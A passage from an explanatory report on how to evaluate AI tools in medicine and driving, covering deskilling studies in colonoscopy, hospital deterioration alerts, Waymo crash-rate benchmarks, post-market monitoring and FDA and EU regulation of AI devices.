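Two weeks is long enough to see whether a chest infection clears up, but untreated high blood pressure can take years to cause a stroke. Longer follow-up isn't always better, because unrelated illness can make a benefit harder to detect. Suppose AI prevents five bad outcomes per 1,000 patients in the first two weeks and none after that. If 2% of the control arm have had a bad outcome by two weeks, a trial needs 10,800 people per arm. If unrelated illness has raised that figure to 20% after a year, detecting the same benefit takes about 99,500 people per arm. Long follow-up makes sense when researchers expect the benefit to grow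 or a harm to appear late.

Loss of skill is one such harm. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days and not on others. It examined colonoscopies done without AI by 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Adenoma detection fell from 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before AI arrived to 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after, which is the fall Sánchez cites. The interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

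On days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is 2.9 percentage points better than on days without it but 3.1 points worse than before AI arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that, if AI caused the fall on days without it, AI may have looked good in earlier trials partly because doctors in the control arm had got worse.

The lower rate on AI days could also have other causes. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they didn't know the reason for the colonoscopy for more than a third of patients. Detection also fell most at the two centres where it had been highest, which could happen by chance after an unusually good period.

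Even if the loss of skill was real, its effect on cancer is uncertain. The average number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after). Doubts about whether finding more small adenomas prevents cancer apply equally to whether finding fewer causes harm.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no lasting loss of skill among 13 doctors in Norway. They followed the doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

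| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Their rate afterwards was still above the starting point, but the increase almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between doctors, because those with high rates had done a larger share of the colonoscopies in the last period.

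The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. The outcomes also differ, because the Norwegian measure leaves out the smallest polyps, which are the easiest to overlook. Neither study randomised the order of the periods, so other changes over time could have affected both. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which chance decides whether each doctor works first with or without AI.

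In Kenya, officers seemed to learn from AI Consult. Over the 2025 study, the share of visits in which the first check gave a red alert fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group, while it stayed between 45% and 50% in the other group. This learning could have affected the later trial, which began four days after the study ended. Some officers in the trial's control arm had probably just spent up to 11 weeks with the tool, and anything they remembered would have made the two arms more alike.

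The fall in red alerts doesn't show whether officers had become better clinicians or only better at writing notes that don't trigger alerts, or whether they would keep their skills without AI Consult. Penda could find out by hiding the alerts from a randomly chosen half of its officers after a year of use, then having physicians examine a sample of both groups' patients.

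## Outcome evidence from real use without randomisation

Penda can hide alerts from a random half of its officers because it controls the software and nobody has to use it. Many organisations won't do this once they believe a system saves lives, and nobody assigns taxi passengers at random to a human driver or a computer. In such cases, evaluators know what happened with the system in use and have to estimate what would have happened without it. They can base the estimate on, for example, an earlier period or human drivers on the same streets. If the earlier period or the human drivers differ in some other way that affects the outcome, the result is wrong, and more data of the same kind won't correct it.

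### Before and after an alert

The Epic Deterioration Index, from the same company as the sepsis model, estimates a hospital patient's risk of getting seriously worse. It updates the estimate every 15 minutes using vital signs, laboratory results, nursing assessments and age. At RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, a score in the highest band triggers an alert to the rapid response team, critical-care staff who go to patients who need urgent help.

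A 2026 study in *NEJM AI* by Nahass, Hanna and colleagues, covering 23,132 patients at 11 hospitals, compared high-risk patients before and after the group introduced this system. According to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*, deaths fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, and the share of hospital stays with a call to the team rose from 25.3% to 37.5%. Transfers to intensive care did not increase significantly.

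A before-and-after comparison assumes that outcomes would have stayed the same without the change, apart from any differences the researchers adjust for. The odds of death fell by 24% in the raw figures and by 18% after adjustment for risk, so recorded differences between the earlier and later patients seem to explain about a quarter of the raw fall. Unrecorded differences could explain more of it.

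The hospitals also changed several things at once. The researchers credit a combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the health record and automatic calls to the team, so the study can't show how much the score itself contributed. The score requires Epic's record system, and Becker's Hospital Review reported that the group was still moving to it, with completion due in October 2024. For hospitals that switched late, the "before" period may therefore have fallen in their first months with unfamiliar software, when care could have been worse than usual.

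Even the group of high-risk patients may have changed. If staff start measuring vital signs more often, more people with mild problems may reach the highest band. Suppose 1,000 patients reach it before the change and 231 die. If the same numbers recur afterwards, but another 331 patients also reach the band and 5% of them die, the death rate falls from 23.1% to 18.6% even though no lives were saved. Risk adjustment would remove some of this effect, and comparing the number of high-risk patients per 1,000 admissions in each period would show whether the group had grown.

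The size of the fall is another reason for caution. Lowering the odds of death by 18% would reduce a death rate of 23.1% to about 19.8%, or 3.3 fewer deaths per 100 patients. There were 12.2 more stays with a team call per 100. If these extra calls explained the whole fall, about one in four would have had to save a life. The team may also have reached other patients sooner, which would make the fall more plausible. The programme plausibly saved lives, but the 18% figure is weak evidence of how many.

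The estimate also depends on the existing trend in mortality. *Reduction in hospital-wide mortality after implementation of a rapid response team*, an older study, found that deaths fell from 15.5 to 13.7 per 1,000 discharges, or 139 fewer deaths than the old rate would have produced. When the researchers allowed for the trend over the previous three years, the estimate rose to 264. The same adjustment would lower the estimate at a hospital where mortality was already falling.

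Hospitals that have not yet adopted a system can show the trend more directly. RWJBarnabas introduced the alerts at one hospital before the other ten, so researchers could subtract the change in outcomes at the waiting hospitals from the change at the first. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that outcomes would have changed by the same amount at all the hospitals without the alerts.

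*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) used a stronger design, regression discontinuity, to evaluate the same score at one academic hospital. The design compares patients just above the alert threshold, who get the intervention, with nearly identical patients just below it, who do not. If outcomes jump at the threshold, the intervention is the likely cause, provided nothing else relevant changes abruptly at that score. The result applies only to patients near the threshold. Among 9,938 patients, the study found that the risk of a combined outcome (a rapid response call, transfer to intensive care or cardiopulmonary arrest) was 10.4 percentage points lower with the intervention. That outcome counts a rapid response call as a failure, whereas the alert at RWJBarnabas was supposed to help by prompting more calls, so the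 two results confirm each other less clearly than they seem to.

### Reconstructing a trial from records

Researchers can create a false benefit by grouping patients according to what happened after an alert. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* studied 2,906 ward patients who triggered an alert that staff were free to ignore. It compared the 1,409 whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours with the rest, whom it called the "usual care" group. Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06% of the first group and 2.07% of the second.

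A patient whose heart stopped two hours after the alert, before a doctor came, could be counted under usual care for that reason alone. The percentages correspond to about 15 arrests among reviewed patients and 31 under usual care. If eight of those 31 patients would have had a review later that day, moving them to the reviewed group would give each group 23 arrests.

Target trial emulation is meant to prevent this. Researchers first write the protocol of the randomised trial they would have liked to run, including who is eligible, what courses of action it compares and when follow-up starts. They then use the records to imitate that trial. Here, follow-up would start at the first alert, and the trial would compare a review within 24 hours with no review.

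At the time of the alert, nobody knows which course a patient's care will follow, so analysts can put a copy of each patient in each arm. They remove a copy once the patient's care departs from that arm's plan, and give more weight to similar patients who remain. If a patient arrests after two hours without a review, the arrest then counts in both arms and favours neither.

This fixes the timing, but it still assumes that the records contain everything that influenced both the review and the outcome. If doctors did not review some dying patients for reasons they didn't record, the analysis would wrongly attribute the resulting difference in outcomes to the alert.

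Off-policy evaluation goes further and estimates how a rule would perform before anyone follows it. It uses the past cases in which people happened to do what the rule recommends, and weights them to represent the rest, much as in the bail example:

estimated outcome rate = (1 / *n*) × Σ (outcome / probability of the decision made), summed over cases where the decision matched the rule

Imagine that a hospital has these records of 1,000 patients:

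| Risk score | Deaths when the team went | Deaths when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| High | 60 of 400 | 25 of 100 |
| Moderate | 4 of 100 | 20 of 400 |

In total, 109 patients died. A new rule would send the team to every high-risk patient and no moderate-risk ones, which takes the same 500 visits. In each row, staff did what the rule recommends for 80% of patients, so the estimated number of deaths under the rule is 60/0.8 + 20/0.8 = 100, nine fewer than occurred.

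As with bail, unrecorded reasons for the decisions can bias the estimate. The estimate is also unreliable when staff rarely did what the rule recommends. If they did so for only 2% of similar patients, each of those patients stands for 50, and a few unusual cases can determine the result. Treatments with many steps are even harder to evaluate. If clinicians agree with a rule 80% of the time at each of 12 decisions, only about 7% of patients' records match it at every step.

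### Waymo against human drivers

The crash rate of human drivers in the same cities serves as an estimate of what would have happened without Waymo's system. This assumes that those drivers would have crashed at the same rate if they had driven Waymo's miles.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver through January 2025. The Waymo crash data come from reports that NHTSA requires. The human benchmark comes from police crash records and state mileage data, limited to the same kinds of vehicle, road and place. The comparison excludes freeways.

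Crash rates also need to be compared in the same unit. Police-reported crashes in the US involve about 1.8 vehicles each, so in 2022 there were 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo's rate counts its own crashed vehicles, so comparing it with 1.9 instead of 3.3 would make its crash rate relative to the US average look nearly twice as high as it is.

The researchers then adjust the benchmark for location, because crash rates are higher in dense parts of a city:

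benchmark = Σ (share of Waymo's miles in an area × human crash rate in that area)

If human drivers have six crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and Waymo does three-quarters of its driving downtown, the benchmark is five. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so the police count for these crashes is also divided by 0.68. The benchmarks for airbag deployments and serious injuries are not adjusted for underreporting.

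Over the 56.7 million miles, Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections (interval 87% to 99%). Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists or motorcycles were also significantly rarer, as were single-vehicle injury crashes. No crash type was significantly more common.

Waymo has since extended the record to 271.3 million miles, through June 2026. It reports 82% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark, 82% fewer crashes with an airbag deployment and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The main types of injury crash were:

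| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

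Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are front-to-rear, and in most of these another driver probably ran into the Waymo. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) examined the more severe rear-end crashes of driverless cars from several companies. The driverless car was struck about eight times as often as it struck another vehicle, whereas human drivers are struck and strike others equally often. Abrupt braking could provoke some of these crashes, although Jang found no sign that it distorted the comparison.

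The 95% figure comes from comparing about three serious crashes with the 58 the benchmark predicts. Allowing for chance alone, the true reduction could be anywhere from 85% to 99%. Waymo confirms serious injuries from police reports, and marks a crash as "unknown" when it can't get the report in time. If five of these unknown crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would be 86%.

### How well the Waymo figures hold up

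Waymo measures its own safety here, which is a reason to doubt the results. However, it publishes the data behind them. Federal rules also require it to report crashes, so it has less control over the crash counts than over the methods.

The most useful outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the crash descriptions that companies had filed up to the end of 2024. They left out driverless crashes that a reasonable person would not have reported to the police, instead of adding unreported crashes to the human total. That left 64 Waymo crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had (interval 60% to 75%). The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but this was based on two crashes.

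This check still relies on Waymo's mileage and on the company's own crash descriptions, which can leave things out. Jang had a language model judge the same kind of text, and it rated 240 of 512 crashes with a named police agency as not worth reporting, nearly always because the description didn't mention the police. In Teoh and colleagues' data, 16% of the crashes they left out had some police involvement. If that share also applies to Waymo's driverless crashes, adding back all the left-out crashes with police involvement would raise the count from 64 to about 113. Even under this harsh assumption, Waymo would still show a reduction, though it would fall from 68% to 44%.

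Under-reporting by human drivers can't explain the injury result either. Without Waymo's correction for it, the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%.

Matching the roads makes more difference. Removing the same correction from Waymo's benchmarks allows a comparison with the human rates that Teoh and colleagues calculated for whole urban areas:

| City | Waymo's benchmark: police-reported injury crashes per million miles | Teoh and colleagues' rate |
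|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 1.69 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 2.21 | 1.42 |
| San Francisco | 4.56 | 1.27 |

The two benchmarks agree closely in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's is more than three times as high. Most of that gap is probably because Waymo drives in the dense city, while the urban area includes quieter places. Waymo's adjustment is reasonable in principle, but its San Francisco result depends heavily on it. Using Teoh and colleagues' rate, corrected for under-reporting, would put the reduction in injury crashes there at about 64% instead of 90%. The periods differ somewhat, so this is only a rough check.

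Waymo's benchmark for human driving doesn't adjust for time of day, and neither the human data nor Waymo's include much snow. The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars, so beating it shows an improvement on current driving but doesn't show that Waymo matches a sober, attentive driver. One study by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo used a tougher comparison and found that, over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than people driving recent models.

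Driverless cars also often travel empty, which reduces the number of people who can be hurt. Among the more severe crashes, Jang found injuries in 28% of driverless ones and 66% of comparable human ones. The driverless figure rose to 44% when someone was in the car, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. If all of Waymo's crashes had the injury rate of occupied cars, its 82% reduction in injury crashes would shrink to roughly 72%. Airbags in a Waymo deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and the reduction in airbag crashes is just as large.

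Deaths are still too rare to compare Waymo with human drivers, as Kalra and Paddock's calculation would suggest. At the rate Teoh and colleagues give, human drivers would be involved in about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. Waymo would need to have been in at most one to show a clear improvement. Even if its true rate were half the human one, it would have only a 20% chance of such a result. For this reason, Waymo counts deaths with serious injuries instead of reporting them separately.

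The other companies don't publish enough mileage to compare crash rates, so Jang compared the mix of crash types instead. Single-vehicle crashes made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, and so did crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path. But a company could have a small share of these crashes and still crash too often. In the federal data, only the driverless car was towed in 791 crashes, against 159 in which the other vehicle was, because companies collect cars that can't resume driving by themselves even after minor damage. Using towing as a sign of severity would therefore overstate how bad these crashes were.

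### Monitoring an alert that prevents what it predicts

Crash counts stay meaningful after release because a prevented crash isn't counted. Hospital alerts are harder to check, since successful treatment makes a correct warning look like a false alarm. To measure how large this effect can be, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, took a published model with an AUC of 0.86 and simulated clinicians treating the patients it flagged. As treatment became more frequent and more effective, the apparent AUC fell as low as 0.24, far below chance, although the model's predictions had not changed. It fell that far because the patients who still got worse were mostly ones the model had not flagged.

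Their remedy is to estimate separately how much the model changed treatment and how much treatment changes the outcome:

model's effect = (effect of treatment after release × share treated after) − (effect before × share treated before)

corrected positive predictive value = observed value − model's effect / share flagged

In the earlier blood-pressure example, the alert flagged 200 of 1,000 patients, and only 30 of them (15%) had a drop in blood pressure. If nobody got the treatment before the alert was introduced, 140 patients get it now, and the treatment lowers their risk by 50 percentage points, then the model's effect is −50% × 14% = −7%. The corrected positive predictive value is 15% + 7%/20% = 50%, the same as before anyone acted on the alert. A similar formula brings the sensitivity from an apparent 27% back to 56%.

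Ansari and colleagues tested the method on a million simulated patients in four scenarios. In the simplest, the treatment becomes available at the same time as the model. In the second, the model extends an existing treatment to more patients. The third adds patients who lose a treatment they would previously have had, and the fourth adds something else that promotes the same treatment, such as a new blood test. There, the method uses the event rate among unflagged patients before the model's release, because the new test changes the rate afterwards.

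When the share of patients treated rose by 16 percentage points, the observed sensitivity was about 40% below its true value and the observed positive predictive value was about 65% below its true value. The corrected figures stayed close to the true values in all four scenarios.

The simulation favoured the method, though, because its clinicians ignored information that the model lacked. A real nurse may call for help because a patient looks grey, and if the records don't capture this, the estimated effect of treatment will be wrong. In the example, an estimate of 40 points instead of 50 would give a corrected positive predictive value of 43%. The error grows with the number of extra treatments per alert. It nearly disappears when the total number of treatments can't change, as in a full intensive care unit, where alerts affect who gets a bed but not how many people do.

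The method also assumes that a patient without an alert gets the same care as before, although the lack of an alert may reassure the doctor. It handles only one prediction per patient, so it doesn't yet suit scores that update every 15 minutes, such as Epic's. Withholding scores at random, as Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose, would avoid most of these assumptions, but Ansari and colleagues worry that this puts patients at risk once the model is part of normal care.

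### Warnings before the outcomes arrive

Some outcomes take months or years to appear, and a faulty model can do a lot of harm in that time. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, suggest also checking how well the model predicts an earlier outcome. For a model of 30-day survival, a hospital could monitor its AUC for five-day survival. This measure doesn't have to meet the strict conditions for a surrogate outcome in a trial, because a false alarm only leads someone to investigate.

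A hospital can monitor the model's inputs without waiting for any outcomes. One common tool is the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which adds up small deviations that would look harmless one at a time:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + this week's count − expected count − allowance)

Say a hospital expects ten missing laboratory results a week and allows for two more. It keeps a running total of the excess over twelve and investigates when that total exceeds eight. Weekly counts of 11, 14, 15 and 16 give totals of 0, 2, 5 and 9, so it investigates in the fourth week. A lower limit would catch problems sooner but cause more false alarms. In a simulation by Feng and colleagues, with the limits set for a 5% false alarm rate, a chart detected a change in the relationship between a model's inputs and patients' blood pressure after five more patients.

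An alarm about the inputs doesn't prove that the predictions have become worse. For example, a hospital may start admitting older patients whom the model handles well. Predictions can also become worse while the inputs look normal, if a new treatment changes how those inputs relate to patients' outcomes. Charts of the model's errors can detect this, but they require outcome data, and even five-day survival may reflect the treatment that an alert prompted.

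## What regulators require and how much evidence to ask for

Regulators decide which tests a developer must finish before release and which can wait. In the United States, most medical AI reaches hospitals without a trial to test whether it helps patients.

### The evidence behind authorised devices

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials of every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) to a registered trial. Three devices (0.2%) had a trial whose primary outcome mattered directly to patients, such as death, serious illness, readmission or quality of life. In 28 of the 34 trials, the primary outcome was diagnostic accuracy or another surrogate. The paper describes all 34 trials as prospective, but its breakdown lists four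 as retrospective.

The researchers took their list of devices from the FDA's database and a catalogue kept by the American College of Radiology. They searched PubMed, an index of medical papers, for device names together with words such as "mortality" and "readmission". They also searched it for papers that cited trial registration numbers from the FDA's public summaries of the devices.

This search could have missed a good deal, and Abulibdeh and colleagues mention manufacturers' unpublished studies, unregistered trials and summaries they couldn't open. A summary written at clearance also can't cite a trial that starts later, and the PubMed search would find such a trial only if the paper named the product. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* used a broader measure and found more. At least some prospectively collected data were reported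 for 53 (8%) of 691 devices cleared up to 2023, but a randomised trial was reported for only six.

Even if the search found only one outcome trial in ten, the true share would be about 2%. This figure doesn't show how many devices needed such a trial. The researchers did not sort the devices by risk or autonomy, and software that measures the angle of a bone hardly needs a trial that measures deaths. They also didn't compare these devices with ones that don't use AI, which may have equally little evidence.

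PharmaNewsIntelligence's *Medical AI Device Evaluation Process Could Mask Vulnerabilities* reports on a 2021 study of 130 AI devices approved between 2015 and 2020. Manufacturers had tested 126 of them only retrospectively, including all 54 that the study considered high-risk. Ninety-three devices had no public report of testing at more than one site.

### Clearance by similarity to an earlier device

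US law sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that most AI devices so far have been in Class II, for moderate risk, and generally go through a review called 510(k). The manufacturer has to show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market (the predicate). This can require performance tests, but usually not a trial. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route, which requires evidence that the device itself is safe and effective. Only Class III devices need premarket approval, for which manufacturers must produce clinical evidence.

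Of the 691 devices in the earlier survey, 668 came through 510(k). According to *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery*, 22.8% of the orthopaedic devices reported no clinical testing and relied on their similarity to a predicate, 68.6% reported a retrospective analysis, and 8.6% reported a formal trial.

In a chain of such comparisons, every device may lack an outcome trial, including the first. Performance can also decline along the chain. If reviewers accept a sensitivity two percentage points lower as equivalent, the fifth successor could miss ten more of every 100 cancers than the first device did, even though each successor passed its comparison.

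Developers are free to run trials but have little reason to. Abulibdeh and colleagues point out that investors reward start-ups for getting clearance, and that insurers that cover a cleared device often do so whether or not it improves outcomes. A trial after clearance costs money and may produce unfavorable results.

### The FDA's questions about generative AI

Generative AI fits this system poorly because its inputs and outputs are open-ended. On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until 19 October. The paper is neither guidance nor a policy proposal, and it leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers.

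The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI medical devices places each function of a device on two axes. According to Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), the first runs from information that doesn't direct anyone, through advice to act and action under a clinician's supervision, to full autonomy. The second is how much harm a wrong output could do. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care ranks high even though it is only information. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection ranks below autonomously ordering clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke. Adding "talk to your doctor" to advice doesn't lower its rank.

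Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that a tool can harm patients by sending too few people to hospital, which delays care, or too many, which causes anxiety and unnecessary treatment.

An FDA paper suggests that, before release, manufacturers test the finished product rather than the language model inside it. They would first benchmark it on ten elements, including recognising emergencies, admitting uncertainty, calculating doses and performing equally well for different groups of patients. The second step, "clinical confirmation", could take any of five forms: tests on past patient data, a silent trial, consultations with actors, clinicians' review of real cases, or a prospective study. According to the paper, not every device would need a prospective study. Of the five forms, only a prospective study with a suitable comparison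 group could measure whether patients fare better.

After release, manufacturers might repeat the benchmarks, have clinicians review samples of real output and watch for drift. The FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for this monitoring. Lenz doubts it would follow through, because the agency has offered similar trades before and been reluctant to make them.

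More than 500 comments were submitted, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. Many of the arguments are about who should be responsible for safety and performance. Healthcare providers say it should be developers, who they think are best placed to evaluate their own tools, according to Vaidya (2026), *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*. The telehealth lobby group ATA Action also wants manufacturers held accountable, but it asks for regulatory sandboxes and pre-agreed change plans too (Pennic (2026), *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*).

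Business groups worry more about unpredictable rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but says that manufacturers and reviewers have no consistent way to place a device on them. The Chamber wants worked examples, requirements that rise gradually with risk, and tests of specific tasks instead of general "competency". It also wants the FDA to show when a silent trial would be enough. That is reasonable, though a silent trial can never be enough to show that patients benefit.

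Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper doesn't specify how much evidence each part of the grid would require. The law firm thinks formal guidance could be several steps away. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance followed years later.

### The European Union's AI Act

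The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers much more than medicine. Its high-risk category includes AI in medical devices that need outside certification, as well as AI that triages emergency patients, evaluates eligibility for public benefits or helps police assess someone's risk of offending. Cars mostly come under separate vehicle rules.

Developers of high-risk systems must test them before release against metrics and thresholds set in advance. They must also use suitably representative data, state the system's accuracy, make human oversight possible and monitor the system in use. Meeting these requirements does not prove that people fare better with the system. Under EU device law, medical devices also need a clinical evaluation, which can draw on existing studies.

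The 2024 text applies these duties from 2 August 2026 to the uses it lists, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest, so the duties may begin later than the original dates.

### Should the trial come before or after release?

There is a good case against requiring trials first. Innolitics, a consultancy that makes its money from FDA submissions, argues that a premarket study captures one version of the software on one population, months before launch. The company has to pay for the study before it has any revenue, and some companies will go bankrupt. Monitoring continues for as long as the product is on sale and can catch failures that nobody predicted. Even Abulibdeh and colleagues, who want far more trials, accept that a version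 may be obsolete by the time its trial ends. The version tested in the MASAI trial had already been superseded. Waiting for evidence also harms patients if the tool works. Patients outside the Taiwanese ECG trial went without the tool's life-saving alerts while the evidence was being collected.

People who want trials first can point out that accurate AI systems have often failed to produce benefits. The chatbots that members of the public consulted are one example, and AI Consult, which improved notes without clearly reducing treatment failures, may be another. According to Medical Device Network, the FDA noted in 2025 that retrospective tests and static benchmarks are not designed to predict behaviour in changing, real-world conditions.

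Evidence postponed until after release may never arrive. Once hospitals depend on a tool, a fair comparison becomes harder to arrange, which is why Wong and colleagues could not run a silent trial of Epic's sepsis model. Device makers have also resisted firm obligations. MedTech Dive reports that the trade group AdvaMed, commenting on an earlier FDA request, opposed "duplicative or prescriptive new requirements" for monitoring performance.

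Much of this dispute comes down to how quickly monitoring would expose a tool that does harm. Let *q* be the probability that a tool helps, *b* the yearly benefit if it does and *h* the yearly harm if it doesn't. A trial takes *T* years, and monitoring takes *M* years to reveal the harm and get the tool withdrawn. Leaving aside the cost of the trial and assuming that it gives the right answer, releasing the tool first is better when

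(1 − *q*) × *h* × *M* < *q* × *b* × *T*

Suppose a tool has a 70% chance of saving ten lives a year and a 30% chance of causing ten extra deaths a year, and a trial would take two years. Waiting for the trial would lose an average of 0.7 × 10 × 2 = 14 lives that the tool could have saved. Releasing the tool immediately would cause an average of 0.3 × 10 = 3 extra deaths for each year that the harm went unnoticed. Early release is therefore better only if monitoring would detect a harmful tool within about four years and eight months.

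Repeated benchmarks, clinicians' reviews and drift checks might never do so, because none of them compares patients who had the tool with similar patients who didn't. The FDA's proposed trade therefore makes sense only if the monitoring includes such a comparison. For example, hospitals could adopt the tool in random order, and the manufacturer would lose its authorisation if it didn't report outcomes by an agreed date.

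Trials of software can also be faster than the critics suggest. The trial of AI Consult enrolled all its patients within four months. It was quick because Penda already had the tool in its clinics and the researchers followed patients for only two weeks. A cancer screening trial takes longer because researchers have to wait for cancers to appear.

### Evidence in stages

Abulibdeh and colleagues propose three phases: retrospective tests on diverse data before clearance, a prospective study of at least 500 people around the time of clearance, and a multi-centre outcome trial of at least 2,000 people afterwards. The order is sensible, but the numbers aren't well founded. They defend 500 by noting that most existing trials are smaller, but that isn't evidence of what a study of 500 people can show. If none of the 500 suffers a serious error, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%.

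A trial with 1,000 people in each arm has an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 20% to about 15%. If only 2% of patients die under usual care, the tool would have to cut the rate to about 0.6% for the trial to have the same chance of detecting the change. The required trial size should depend on how common the outcome is and how large an effect would matter.

It also helps to tie each stage to a decision, so that everyone knows what a pass allows:

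| Stage | What it tests | What a pass allows |
|---|---|---|
| Past cases | Accuracy at other sites and in every stratum, using only inputs available at the time | Connecting the model to live data |
| Silent trial | Accuracy on live data, missing inputs, number of alerts | Showing the output to a few users |
| Limited use under supervision | How people respond, which errors they catch, serious incidents | Starting an outcome trial or a randomised rollout |
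| Outcome trial or randomised rollout | Whether people fare better | General use and claims of benefit |
| Monitoring | Changes in inputs, errors and outcomes | Continued use |

The testing a tool needs before general release should depend on its place on the FDA's two axes. Software that suggests a cream for a mild rash could go on sale after the first two stages and a short test with users. A sepsis alert that a clinician checks could enter wider use through a randomised rollout. A system that orders clot-dissolving drugs by itself should first go through an outcome trial in which a doctor approves each order. It should then have a separate test without that approval, because the first trial's results would partly depend on the doctor catching errors.

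The same stages work outside medicine, with some changes. The Dane County trial showed that a court can randomise whether a judge sees a risk score. No trial of driverless cars before release could be large enough to measure the death rate, so regulators have to rely on engineering evidence and supervised driving, then let the fleet grow in steps as its record on injury crashes improves.

### What survives an update

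The FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay much the same. According to the Congressional Research Service, larger changes generally require a new submission. In the past, few manufacturers filed one. *Performance evaluation methods for improvements at post-market* found 69 AI devices for detecting, diagnosing or triaging disease on the US market in June 2022, and manufacturers had resubmitted only eight of them to the FDA as improved versions of the same product.

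Some earlier evidence still applies after a model update. A trial of an alert tests at least three things together: whether the model flags the right patients, whether staff act on the alert, and whether acting helps. An update mainly raises doubt about whether the model flags the right patients, but it can also affect whether staff act.

| What changes | What still holds | What needs new evidence |
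|---|---|---|
| Code, with identical outputs | Everything | A rerun on stored cases to confirm that the outputs match |
| Alert threshold | How well the model ranks patients | Missed cases, number of alerts, staff response |
| Model retrained for the same task | Whether treatment helps the kinds of patient already studied | Accuracy in every stratum, calibration, a silent run |
| Underlying language model | Test cases and their reference standard | Nearly everything about the output and how users respond to it |
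| Users or level of supervision | Accuracy on the same inputs | How people act on the output, and outcomes |

Better accuracy alone doesn't guarantee that a new version of a model will keep the old version's benefit. Suppose the old version of an alert catches 800 of 1,000 sepsis cases, staff act on half of those alerts, and acting saves one patient in ten. That saves 40 lives. The new version catches 850 cases but raises twice as many false alarms, and staff now act on only a third of the correct alerts, so it saves about 28 lives.

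A manufacturer can agree some changes with the FDA in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The plan lists the intended modifications, states how the manufacturer will test each one and what result it must reach, and assesses the risks. An update that stays within the plan and passes its tests needs no new submission. According to Covington, such plans appeared as early as 2020, before Congress authorised them. The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for systems that continue to learn after release.

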